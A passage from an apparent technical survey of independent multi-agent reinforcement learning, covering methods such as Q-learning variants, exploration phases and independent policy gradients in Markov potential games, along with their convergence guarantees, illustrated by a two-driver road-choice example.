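Their experiments with two to five players used a larger version of the penalty game. The team earned 10 if at least half the players chose a and the rest c, but lost 100 if fewer than half chose a and the rest c. It earned 2 if at least half chose b and the rest c. Independent Q-learners found a best outcome in every run, whatever the team's size. In a second version, the reward for b was random, sometimes 12 but below 10 on average. The success rate was 100 percent with two players and 98 percent with three,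 but only 6 percent with four and 10 percent with five, although the larger teams played more rounds, up to 80,000.

Having many players sometimes does less damage. Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface of 270 actuators pushing an object to a target. Each actuator learned separately from the object's position and a common reward. After 300 trials, Q-learners needed about 20 steps, compared with about three for the best policy. The object still hit the edges about four times per trial, and the learners' policies kept changing. Only 16 actuators affected the object at a time, so most exploration did no harm.

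### Stale experience in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The learner stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it. Random samples are less alike than consecutive steps, which makes training more stable. For a lone learner, an old record of state, action, reward and next state remains valid, because the environment still responds to that action in the same way.

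In a Markov game, the record also depends on what the other players did. Suppose Ruth keeps her last 1,000 crossings in a buffer, all from a period when Omar crossed on a quarter of open mornings. If he starts crossing on three quarters of them, the true average rises from 25 to 35 minutes, but the buffer's average passes 30 only after 500 more crossings. She could use a smaller buffer, but her samples would be more alike. Yongacoglu and colleagues warn that learners relying on historical data may respond to outdated strategies.

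Early work on independent deep Q-learning turned the replay buffer off because it made performance worse. Amato attributes this to a different effect, which is that each player draws its own random sample, so players may update from very different episodes even if they gather their experience together. Concurrent experience replay makes every player train on the same episodes and time steps. The players can keep their data private, but they need buffers of equal size and the same random seeds. The strict definition of independent learning rules out such shared randomness. This remedy also leaves the data as old as before.

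### Reacting less to bad outcomes

If all players share a reward, a player can treat a bad result as somebody else's mistake. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning (2000) takes this to the extreme:

Q_i(s, a_i) ← max{Q_i(s, a_i), r + γ max Q_i(s′, u)}.

The table's entries start low and can only rise. In the climbing game, a player's entry for action a becomes 11 once both players have chosen a at the same time, and later rewards of −30 do not lower it. Each player also keeps its current action until it finds a better one, so that when several combinations of actions are equally good, the players do not choose actions from different combinations.

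In games with a shared reward and no randomness in rewards or transitions, this method has been proved to find an optimal joint policy. The proof covers any number of players, but it guarantees convergence only in the limit and gives no rate. The players can learn the value of the best joint action only after they happen to play it. If 20 players with three actions each choose at random, this takes about 3.5 billion rounds on average. Each update still takes as little computation as before, but the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of players.

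The optimistic rule also handles randomness poorly, because an entry raised by a lucky reward never falls. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets entries fall slowly. It uses the learning rate α if the target is above the current entry and a smaller rate β if it is below. Setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, and β = 0 gives essentially the optimistic rule.

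The entries settle where the average upward and downward steps cancel. If α is ten times β and the partner in the climbing game chooses at random, the row player's entries settle around 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, so a now ranks first. It also ranks first for the column player.

The same bias exaggerates noisy rewards. In one variant of the climbing game, the players earn 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose b, so the average is still 7. Once they choose b together every time, each player's estimate for b settles at about 12.7, above the 11 they would get if both chose a. A smaller β makes the players more tolerant of one another's exploration but also makes them overestimate noisy rewards more. The problem is worse in large teams because they have more exploration to tolerate.

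Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. In Wei and Luke's version, a player always accepts a result that is at least as good as its current entry. It accepts a worse one with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where T is a temperature for that state and action, and θ is a constant that the designer chooses. In a game with one state, T starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 percent each time the player takes the action. With θ = 1, the player accepts 2 percent of bad results at first, 22 percent after 500 tries and 95 percent after 1,000. It ignores its partner's early blunders, and later takes an ordinary average, which corrects for lucky rewards.

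Wei and Luke tuned each of these methods separately for each version of the climbing game, then compared them in 10,000 runs per version. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the best joint action.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward for b with b | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 28 | 39 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 75 | 26 |
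| Lenient learning | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Lenient learning was the most reliable, but it was slow, and the best θ ranged from 10 to 10 million across these three versions. It also depended on having a lenient partner. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the game with fixed rewards, the two reached the best outcome in only 27 of 10,000 runs.

Experiments support hysteretic and lenient learning, but neither has a convergence theorem for many players or a convergence rate. Wei and Luke's algorithm can run with any number of players, but they tested it only with two. Matignon and colleagues tested hysteretic learners in larger teams. In their penalty game with the random reward, these learners succeeded in 14 percent of runs with four players and 56 percent with five.

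Optimism also makes sense only if the players want the same thing. When Ruth gets stuck behind Omar on the bridge, he isn't making a mistake that he will later correct, so if she ignores her slow trips, she will keep joining the jam.

### Exploration phases

Another approach is to hold everyone's policy fixed for a while so that the single-player proof applies, as Yorulmaz and colleagues do with blocks of episodes. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) presents such an algorithm for players that see the shared state and their own costs but are "completely oblivious" to one another. During each phase of learning, every player runs Q-learning while following a fixed policy with some exploration. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy is no longer a best reply switches to one with probability 1 − λ, where λ is called inertia. Otherwise it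 keeps its policy for another phase.

Without inertia, Ruth and Omar could alternate forever. If both are on the bridge, both learn that the river road is faster and switch to it. In the next phase, both find that the bridge is empty and switch back. With λ = 1/2, there is an even chance that only one of them moves, which leaves them on different roads, and that is an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers any number of players, provided the game is "weakly acyclic". This means that from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of switches to strictly better best replies leads to an equilibrium. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes that this class includes teams with a common reward and Markov potential games with finitely many states. A Markov potential game has a function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player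 alone changes policy. Every improvement by a single player therefore raises the potential. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, a sequence of such improvements must end at an equilibrium.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that play converges to equilibrium with probability one in large classes of games, but they do not bound the number of phases this takes. The dependence on inertia suggests that the number could be large. If 20 drivers all want to change and each does so with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly one moves is about 1 in 52,000. If each changes with probability 1/20, the chance rises to 38 percent, but the drivers would have to know roughly how many of them want to change to choose this value. In many games several players can move at once without harm, so the real delay may be much shorter.

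Phases help with relative overgeneralisation, because a player evaluates its actions against its partner's actual policy, with only a little exploration mixed in. The players can still end up at the wrong equilibrium. If two players start the climbing game with random actions, estimate their values exactly and use an inertia of 1/2, the best replies in the payoff table lead them to a payoff of 11 one time in three and 7 otherwise. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that Arslan and Yüksel's algorithms do not guarantee the team optimum, and presents a variant that guarantees it for teams.

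Like those blocks, the phases need a shared schedule, so *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Arslan and Yüksel's method as requiring coordination. The unsynchronised version covers the case where players update at different times.

### Gradual changes between phases

Exploration can also change which replies are best. Suppose the row player in the climbing game has settled on b but picks a random action with probability ε. Once ε exceeds about 8 percent, the column player does better with c than with b, because b yields −30 whenever the row player tries a. Arslan and Yüksel's guarantee therefore requires exploration to stay below a level that depends on the game.

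Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, remove this restriction. Their players use the update called Expected SARSA, with the target

r + γ Σ π_i(u | s′) Q_i(s′, u),

where π_i is the player's ε-greedy policy. The player thus takes into account that it will go on exploring, instead of assuming that it will always choose the best action. At the end of a phase, it moves the Q-values that determine its behaviour only part of the way towards the newly learned ones. With some probability it leaves them unchanged, as in Arslan and Yüksel's method.

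Martucci and colleagues prove convergence for any number of players and any ε between 0 and 1, if the game is weakly acyclic when everyone explores. For any probability below one, there is a finite phase length and a finite number of phases after which the players will be at an equilibrium with at least that probability. The theorem gives no formula for either number, and hence no convergence rate. The equilibrium is also only guaranteed to be one among policies that explore. With 10 percent exploration in the climbing game, the row player choosing b and the column player choosing c is such an equilibrium, although the payoff is only 6 when neither explores.

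However, gradual updates are slow. If a player closes a tenth of the gap after each phase, it needs 29 phases to reduce an error of 10 to below 0.5. In the proof, the other players must keep their policies fixed for all the phases that one player needs to change its reply, which becomes less likely with more players.

The size of the updates can also affect which equilibrium the players reach. Martucci and colleagues studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember whether both cooperated in the previous round. For some payoffs, exploration rates and discount factors, the game has one equilibrium in which both always defect and another in which they cooperate as long as both did so in the previous round. Smaller updates made cooperation more likely in some of these games and defection more likely in others, depending on the differences between the players' Q-values. Which equilibrium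 they reach matters in practice, for example when Q-learners set prices.

### Satisficing paths

Best replies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors and to scissors is rock, so the game is not weakly acyclic. Its only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that a dissatisfied player must switch to a best reply. Under their rule, a player within ε of its best reply must keep its policy, while any other player may try a different one. They call a sequence of joint policies that follows this rule an ε-satisficing path.

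They prove that such a path leads from every joint policy to an ε-Nash equilibrium in all two-player games and in symmetric games with any number of players. A game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions only swaps their rewards and leaves the next state's probabilities unchanged.

Symmetry makes the path easy to find in theory, because two players with the same policy are either both satisfied or both dissatisfied. The path starts from any group of players who share a policy. If a player outside the group is dissatisfied, that player adopts the group's policy. If only the group is dissatisfied, all its members adopt the policy of a player outside it. The group grows by at least one player each time, so everyone soon has the same policy. Then either everyone is satisfied, which is an equilibrium, or everyone is dissatisfied and can switch to a symmetric equilibrium in one step.

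The players cannot follow these directions, because they do not see one another's policies. In Yongacoglu and colleagues' algorithm for symmetric games, players evaluate their policies in exploration phases, as Arslan and Yüksel's players do. Dissatisfied players then choose from a finite grid of policies, sometimes at random. The grid includes randomised policies, which are needed for an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. If all players use this algorithm, they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. The guarantee covers games with many players, but it is a long-run result with no rate of convergence.

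Random search can take an extremely long time. Suppose 20 drivers each choose among 11 probabilities of crossing the bridge, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If they all had to hit one particular combination at once, each attempt would have about a 1 in 7 × 10^20 chance of succeeding. The drivers may find other paths or equilibria much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Two timescales

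Players can do without phases if they update their values faster than their policies. In Maheshwari and colleagues' method, each player updates its estimated Q-values after every step and also shifts its policy slightly:

π_i(s) ← π_i(s) + β_n [b_i(s) − π_i(s)].

Here b_i(s) is the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value in s, and n counts the visits to that state. The policy's step size β_n shrinks faster than the Q-values' learning rate α_n. For example, if α_n = n^(−0.6) and β_n = 1/n, the learning rate is about 6 times as large as the policy step after 100 visits, and about 40 times as large after 10,000. Eventually the policies change so slowly relative to the Q-values that they are almost constant, and the Q-values can adjust to them.

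Maheshwari and colleagues prove that, in Markov potential games with any finite number of players, the players' policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one. Once their value estimates are nearly correct, each player's policy moves towards a better reply, and these small changes raise the potential. The players see the shared state and their own rewards, and each can use its own step sizes. The proof requires that play can keep reaching every state.

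This theorem also concerns the limit and gives no rate. The shrinking steps make it hard to correct a policy late in learning. With β_n = 1/n, a driver who has seen 10,000 open mornings needs another 10,000 to halve the probability of an action that has become worse. Neural-network methods such as independent PPO also restrict how far a policy moves in one update, but usually without a comparable proof.

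In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no potential can rise whenever either of them improves. Sayin and colleagues (2021) found independent dynamics that converge in these games, but with the timescales reversed, so that policies change quickly and values slowly. If the values of future states are fixed, each state is a one-shot zero-sum game whose rewards include what the players expect to gain later. The players first come close to an equilibrium of this game. Their estimates of the state's value then move slowly towards the value of that equilibrium, which slightly changes the one-shot games in the other states.

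Ozdaglar and colleagues explain why the fast part works using a simplified continuous-time process in which each player's strategy moves steadily towards its current best reply. In a zero-sum game, the total that the players could gain by switching to their best replies immediately keeps falling until it reaches zero. Neither player can then gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. The slow part works because repeatedly replacing each state's value with the value of its one-shot game converges to a single set of values, an argument Shapley used in 1953.

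Ozdaglar and colleagues report convergence even in their minimal-information setting. For two-player zero-sum games, *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* instead separates the players' learning speeds, so that one learns quickly and the other slowly. The players reach an approximate equilibrium, but they have to decide beforehand which of them will learn slowly.

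These zero-sum guarantees cover two players, and extending them to many would be much harder than it sounds. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the others' rewards. A method that always found an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games would therefore find one in every two-player game, including those that are not zero-sum.

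## Independent policy gradients in Markov potential games

Unlike zero-sum games, Markov potential games have convergence guarantees for any number of players. Any change that improves one player's own return also raises a potential function shared by all players, so players who each follow their own policy gradient raise the potential together if their steps are small enough. Researchers have proved that convergence takes at most a number of update rounds that grows polynomially, instead of exponentially, with the number of players.

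### The potential function

Let Φ be the potential, which is a function of the joint policy. Its defining property is

Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every starting state and all policies. In other words, each player's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on what the others do.

Take Ruth and Omar on a single open morning, ignoring wear. Let Φ be −60 if they choose the same road and −50 if they choose different ones. If Ruth leaves a crowded bridge for the river road, her trip shortens from 40 minutes to 30, and Φ rises by 10. If both are on the river road and she moves to the bridge, her trip shortens from 30 minutes to 20, and Φ also rises by 10. Φ differs from the negative of their total travel time, because that total is 80 minutes when both cross the bridge and 60 when both take the river road, while Φ is −60 in both cases.

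Neither driver needs to know the potential function Φ, which appears only in the proofs. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that every Markov potential game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, so it has no potential function.

### Which games have a potential

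If all players receive the same reward, their common value is the potential. A game is also a Markov potential game if each state, taken on its own, is a potential game and the players do not influence which state comes next. Ruth and Omar would be playing such a game if the weather alone decided when the bridge needed repairs.

When crossings wear out the bridge, the game does not quite have a potential. In a game with a potential, if players change their policies one at a time and end up where they started, the movers' gains must sum to zero. Suppose both players take the river road during repairs, and Ruth crosses the bridge on half of all open mornings while Omar never does. Ruth switches to crossing every open morning, Omar switches to crossing on half of them, Ruth goes back to half, and Omar goes back to never. With a discount factor of 0.9, the movers' gains sum to a loss of about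 0.16 minutes. This happens because Ruth's wear on the bridge changes how often Omar's choice matters to her, so the part of her value that would depend only on Omar's policy in a potential game also depends on her own.

Leonardos and colleagues give a more drastic example with two states. Player 1 earns 2 in the first state and player 2 earns 2 in the second, whatever they do. Each picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. The players have nothing to compete for within each state, but in the first state player 1 wants the picks to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, so the game has no potential. Conversely, a game can have a potential even if the players' rewards in one state are zero-sum, for example if each player later receives what the other earned there.

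Markov potential games include some games with conflicting interests. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) gives routing games as an example, and Alatur and colleagues mention electricity markets and pollution taxes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) adds fishing from a shared stock and access to a shared communication channel. Whether a particular market or road network qualifies depends on its details, as the worn bridge example shows.

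### Climbing together

Since player i's value differs from Φ only by a term that player i cannot affect, the two have the same gradient with respect to player i's policy:

∂Vᵢ / ∂πᵢ = ∂Φ / ∂πᵢ.

The players' individual gradients together form the full gradient of Φ. After a step, a player's probabilities may no longer sum to one, so it replaces them with the nearest valid ones. Leonardos and colleagues show that the players get the same result whether they do this separately or jointly. The players' independent updates are therefore identical to those of a single learner doing gradient ascent on Φ.

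With exact gradients and small steps, independent policy gradient updates lead to points where no player can improve by following their own gradient. For a single learner in an MDP where every state is visited, such a point is an optimal policy. The same holds for each player when the others' policies are fixed, so the point is a Nash equilibrium, though it may not maximise Φ.

The steps must be small because each player's gradient is calculated as if the others' policies were fixed. Suppose Ruth and Omar each cross with probability 0.25, again on single mornings without wear, so that the bridge saves five minutes on average. If each adds 0.02 to the probability of crossing for every minute saved, both move to 0.35, and the average Φ rises from −56.25 to −55.45. If each adds 0.2 per minute saved, both reach 1 and Φ falls to −60, whereas it would have risen to −52.5 if only one of them had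 taken that step. They then switch roads together at every later step.

More players make this worse. With steps of size η, the gain that N players expect grows roughly as Nη, while the error from their pairwise interactions can grow as N²η². To keep the error below the gain, the steps must shrink in proportion to 1/N, and smaller steps mean more rounds. Leonardos and colleagues use a step of

η = (1−γ)³ / (2γNA),

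where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows linearly with N.

In practice, steps much larger than the formula gives can work. Leonardos and colleagues had eight players choose among four locations, with higher rewards in more crowded ones. If more than four players gathered in one location, the game moved to a "distancing" state with much lower rewards and stayed there until they spread out, two to a location. The formula gives a step of about 10⁻⁸ for this game. With steps of 10⁻⁴, the players in all ten runs learned to split evenly between the two best locations, and to spread out in the distancing state. Steps of 10⁻³ did not converge reliably. The theorem may not cover this experiment, because the players' choices determine the next state and it is not obvious that the game has an exact potential.

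### Two forms of policy mirror descent

The algorithm that Alatur and colleagues analyse is called policy mirror descent. In each state s, player i picks the new probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) Q̄ᵢ(s, a) − (1/η) D(p, πᵢ(· | s)).

The sum favours actions with high averaged Q-values. D measures how far p is from the current policy, so the second term discourages large changes. All players update their policies at the same time, and the choice of D determines the form of the update.

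If D is based on the squared straight-line distance, the result is projected Q-ascent:

πᵢ(· | s) ← Proj[πᵢ(· | s) + η Q̄ᵢ(s, ·)],

where Proj finds the nearest valid probabilities. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, proposed this update because the ordinary policy gradient also contains the factor d(s)/(1−γ), which makes learning slow in rarely visited states. When Ruth's discounted time was 90 percent open mornings and 10 percent repairs, her policy for repair mornings would have moved at a ninth of the speed for the same difference in Q-values. Projected Q-ascent leaves the factor out.

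The other choice of D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]. It gives the multiplicative weights update:

πᵢ(a | s) ← πᵢ(a | s) e^(η Q̄ᵢ(s, a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The same update is known as the natural policy gradient, because it also results from rescaling an ordinary gradient step by how sensitive the policy is to each of its parameters.

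A one-step game with two players and two actions shows both at work. Each player earns 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. At first both choose at random, so the averaged Q-values are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. With η = 1, multiplicative weights raises the probability of A to

0.5e^0.5 / (0.5e^0.5 + 0.5e^0.25) ≈ 0.562,

and the team's expected reward rises from 0.375 to 0.412. Projected Q-ascent with the same η raises the probability of A to 0.625 and the reward to 0.461. This does not make it the better method, since η means something different in each.

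If both players choose A with probability p, A is worth p to each of them and B is worth (1−p)/2, so A is better only if p is above 1/3. If they start at p = 0.3, one step of multiplicative weights lowers p to about 0.290, and they continue towards B. The team's reward rises from 0.335 to 0.336 in that first step, even though they are moving towards the worse equilibrium. If they start at exactly 1/3, they stay there.

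### From N to √N

Over T rounds, Nash regret is

(1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ max [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Vᵢ(π⁽ᵗ⁾)],

where the inner maximum runs over player i's alternative policies π′ᵢ. Theorists call the largest gain available in one round the Nash gap. It can grow while the potential rises. In the example, a player who switched to A for certain would have gained 0.125 in the first round and 0.150 in the second.

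Alatur and colleagues prove that projected Q-ascent reduces Nash regret to ε in a number of rounds that grows linearly with N, while multiplicative weights does so in a number that grows as √N. They assume that the potential is an expected discounted sum of a function φ(s, a) of the state and joint action, whose largest absolute value is φ_max.

The players update simultaneously, but the proof treats their changes as if they happened one at a time. Player 1 switches to its new policy while the others keep their old ones, then player 2 switches, and so on. The change in the joint policy is exactly the sum of these N changes.

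Player i calculated its update from everyone's old policies, although in this sequence players 1 to i−1 have already switched. The change in Φ therefore consists of the gain that the players calculated and an error due to the earlier switches. With multiplicative weights, the calculated gain is at least K/η, where K is the sum of the KL divergences between each player's new and old policies. (K also averages over states, which does not affect the argument.)

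The bound on player i's error is proportional to φ_max, to the distance that player i has moved and to the distance that the others' joint policy has moved, where distance means total difference in probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits a distance to about the square root of the corresponding KL divergence. KL divergence adds over independent players, so the divergence between the new and old joint policies is K. The second distance is therefore at most about √K, a bound that doesn't require adding up the individual distances.

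For example, if each of 100 players changes its policy by a divergence of 0.0001, each moves a distance of about 0.01. Adding these distances suggests that the joint policy may have moved by 1. But the joint divergence is only 0.01, so the joint policy has moved by about 0.1. In general, if each of N players has divergence k, using the joint divergence lowers the estimate from N√k to √(Nk). Multiplying this by each player's own distance, √k, and adding over all players gives √N · K, where K = Nk is the joint divergence. Adding the distances instead would give N · K.

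The gain K/η therefore exceeds the error if η is proportional to 1/√N instead of 1/N. What remains of the gain is enough to raise Φ noticeably whenever the Nash gap is large. Since Φ has a maximum, this cannot happen in too many rounds. The result is that Nash regret is at most ε once

T ≥ 12 φ_max² κ √N / ((1−γ)⁴ c ε²).

Here κ reflects how much policies can differ in the states they visit, and is at most the number of states. The constant c is the smallest probability that any player gives to its currently best actions, in any state and any round. For projected Q-ascent, the corresponding number is

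T ≥ 288 φ_max² κ ΣAᵢ / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²),

where ΣAᵢ is the players' total number of actions. This proof adds up the players' individual distances, which is why it yields N.

The paper's step sizes are consistent, but its proposition about the potential and its theorem define η differently. The proposition allows η up to (1−γ)²/(φ_max√N), while the theorem sets η = (1−γ)/(2φ_max√N), which can be larger. According to the appendix, the proposition's η is 1−γ times the η in the update formula, so the theorem's step is half the permitted maximum. The appendix leaves out a factor of 2 when it applies Pinsker's inequality. Correcting this might change the 12 in the bound but not the √N.

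### How the rates compare

All the bounds in the table grow as 1/ε² and assume exact gradients or Q-values. "Range of potential" is the exponent on the size of the potential in each bound.

| Result | Update | Players | Range of potential | Actions per player | Depends on 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Policy gradient | N | 1 | Linear | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Projected Q-ascent | N | 1 | Linear | No |
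| Zhang and colleagues | Natural gradient | N | 2 | Not explicit | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural gradient with log barrier | N | 1 | Linear | No |
| Alatur and colleagues | Projected Q-ascent | N | 2 | Linear | No |
| Alatur and colleagues | Natural gradient | √N | 2 | Not explicit | Yes |

If the number of players, N, rises from 100 to 10,000 with everything else fixed, the bounds proportional to N grow 100-fold and the one proportional to √N grows tenfold. Ding and colleagues' second bound is less sensitive to the number of states but grows as N²/ε⁴.

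*Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improves the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε, matching the single-player case. The bound also depends on a "suboptimality gap", and Alatur and colleagues point out that it applies only after an unknown number of rounds.

These worst-case bounds are very large. With 100 players, φ_max = κ = 1, γ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 billion rounds for natural gradient and 288 billion for projected Q-ascent with ten actions per player. Real learners may need far fewer rounds, because the steps that worked in Leonardos and colleagues' experiment were thousands of times larger than the theory allows. But that experiment always used eight players, so we can't use it to determine how the number of rounds grows with the number of players.

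### A potential that grows with the number of players

The tenfold figure assumes that φ_max stays the same as players join, which is reasonable if they all receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. But if the drivers come in pairs and each pair has its own bridge, the potential is the sum of the pairs' potentials, so it grows in proportion to N. In general, the potential's range is at most N/(1−γ), a bound that Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) quote from Ding and colleagues.

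If φ_max is proportional to N, the natural-gradient bound grows as N^2.5. The bounds from Leonardos et al. and Ding et al. contain the range of the potential only once, so they grow as N². Going from 100 players to 10,000 then multiplies these older bounds by 10,000 and the natural-gradient bound by 100,000. The natural-gradient bound is a better guarantee for teams with a bounded common reward, but not necessarily for large systems in which each player has a separate reward.

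Dividing all rewards by N does not help. It keeps the potential bounded, but it also divides a player's gain from deviating by N, so ε would have to shrink by the same factor for the guarantee to mean the same thing.

### The constant c

The number of actions does not appear in the natural-gradient bound, but it still affects the bound through c. If a player starts by choosing uniformly at random among 100 actions and one of them is best, it gives that action a probability of 0.01, so 1/c is at least 100.

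During learning, c can become much smaller. Suppose one of two equally likely actions is worth 0.1 less than the other for 100 rounds. With η = 1, multiplicative weights reduces its probability to about 0.00005. If the other players then change and this action becomes better by 0.1, the player needs another 100 rounds to bring its probability back to one half. Projected Q-ascent would reduce the probability to zero after ten rounds but would need only ten more to restore it to one half, which is why its bound does not contain c.

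Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a two-player game with one state, three actions for one player and two for the other. Although both started from random play, the natural gradient stalled between about rounds 100 and 400. The gradient and c were nearly zero, but a player could still have gained by deviating. They also cite a proof that c can be exponentially small in the number of states.

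We don't know how c depends on N. It is a minimum over all players, so a single player that gives its current best action a probability near zero makes c small. If c fell as 1/√N, the bound would be linear in N again.

Zhang and colleagues remove c from the bound by adding a log barrier, λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), to each player's objective. The barrier pushes the player away from policies that almost never use some action, and the player can compute it from its own policy. However, the bound becomes linear in both N and the number of actions, and the players settle slightly away from an equilibrium of the original game. The natural-gradient version can also become numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues had to cap its steps. Alatur and colleagues leave open whether one can remove c and keep √N.

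### Other conditions on the guarantee

The proof that c stays above zero assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated, meaning that each has no other fixed point within some distance of it. Even a simple road network can violate this assumption. If the river road has two identical lanes and Ruth ends up there, any split between the lanes is a fixed point, and these splits form a continuous line. The log-barrier method does not need this assumption.

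The players also need to know N, or at least an upper limit on it, to choose their step size. If they underestimate N, they may overshoot, as Ruth and Omar did, and if they overestimate it, they learn slowly.

A bigger restriction is that every player receives its exact averaged Q-values in each round, so the √N applies to the number of updates, not the amount of experience needed to make them. When players estimate their gradients from samples, Leonardos and colleagues' bound grows as 1/ε⁶ and Ding and colleagues' as 1/ε⁵. Reducing the error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies these bounds by a million and 100,000 respectively, compared with 100 for exact values. Alatur and colleagues expect the extension to sampled values to be straightforward for projected Q-ascent but harder for the natural gradient, because noise might drive c to zero. Maheshwari and colleagues' two-timescale method learns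 from each player's own rewards, but its convergence guarantee has no rate.

Finally, the guarantee concerns an average over rounds. If Nash regret is at most ε, the joint policy in at least one round was an ε-Nash equilibrium, but that round may not have been the last. Each player can measure only its own possible gain, so the players would have to share their measurements to find that round. They could instead draw a past round at random, which would usually give a gap not far above ε, but they would all have to draw the same one. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* proves that the final policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the steps are small enough, but it gives no convergence rate.

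An ε-Nash equilibrium can have low rewards, and this can become a bigger problem with more players. Suppose ten players play the game with A and B, and earn something only if all ten choose the same action. They earn 1 if they all choose A, but only about 0.0015 on average if everyone chooses at random. A player that switches from random play to always choosing A gains only 0.0005, so random play is already an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.0005.

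### When the environment reacts to the policies

So far the rules of the game have stayed fixed while the players learned. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj and colleagues let the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the players' policies, an effect they call "performative". For example, a city might retime its traffic lights in response to how drivers usually behave.

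This calls for a different kind of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no player gains by deviating if the environment stays as the current policies have made it. In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a deviation must also take into account how the environment would react. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists, and that it is also a δ-Nash equilibrium with

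δ = [ω_r + γ ω_p √S / (1−γ)] / (1−γ).

Here ω_r and ω_p bound how much rewards and transitions can change when policies change, and S is the number of states. δ can be large even when ω_r and ω_p are small. With ω_r = ω_p = 0.01, four states and γ = 0.9, δ is 1.9, while players' values range from 0 to 10.

For the natural gradient, the bound on the number of rounds still contains √N, plus a separate term for the environment's reaction. The players' average gain from deviating, with the environment held fixed, goes to zero. This analysis assumes that φ lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier concern about a growing potential also applies here. For projected Q-ascent, the bound includes an error that grows roughly as N² and that more rounds do not remove.

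Sahitaj and colleagues tested the methods in the distancing game and in a congestion game, with gradients estimated from play. The players generally needed more rounds when the environment reacted more strongly. At one of the strongest settings in the distancing game, where the environment replaced 15 percent of the players' actions, the policies kept moving within a region instead of settling. The natural gradient usually settled faster than projected Q-ascent. Adding the log barrier made it faster still, but sometimes left players able to gain a lot by deviating. Most of these comparisons measure the distance to the final policies of the same run, so they show how quickly the players settled but not how close they came to an equilibrium.

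### Games with an approximate potential

Ruth and Omar's worn-bridge game almost has a potential. In a Markov α-potential game, when one player changes policy, the change in that player's value and the change in the potential differ by at most α. The loop of four policy changes left a discrepancy of 0.16 minutes, so α is at least 0.04 minutes. Every game with bounded rewards satisfies the definition for a large enough α, so the definition is useful only when α is small.

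Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, replaces the exact Q-values with the costs that players experience. Each player sees the shared state, its own action and its own cost. In one version, all players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and Nash regret falls roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds. In the other, each player updates its policy after every step, but only for the state it has just visited, and regret falls roughly as T^(−2/15) over T steps. Reducing this part of the regret bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds in the first version and about 32 million times as many steps in the second.

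Both bounds also include terms that more data do not remove. These terms depend on α, on any lasting bias in the players' estimates, and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. The last quantity is 0.1 for Ruth, because crossing raises the chance of repairs by ten percentage points. It would be much smaller in a city with thousands of drivers.

Etesami's bounds do not contain κ, which can be as large as the number of states, but they assume that from any starting point the players visit each state within H steps with probability at least p. Players can visit at most H different states in H steps, so H must be at least p times the number of states. A game with very many states therefore remains slow to learn.

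The main application is a congestion game in which each road or machine has its own state. That state depends mostly on how heavily the players use the road or machine. If one player's choice hardly affects how these states evolve, the game is close to having a potential, and the fixed error terms are small. Etesami uses such a game to model job owners who choose among machines and learn only from their own delays. An earlier method for these games needed a central computer to find an equilibrium of a large game in every round.

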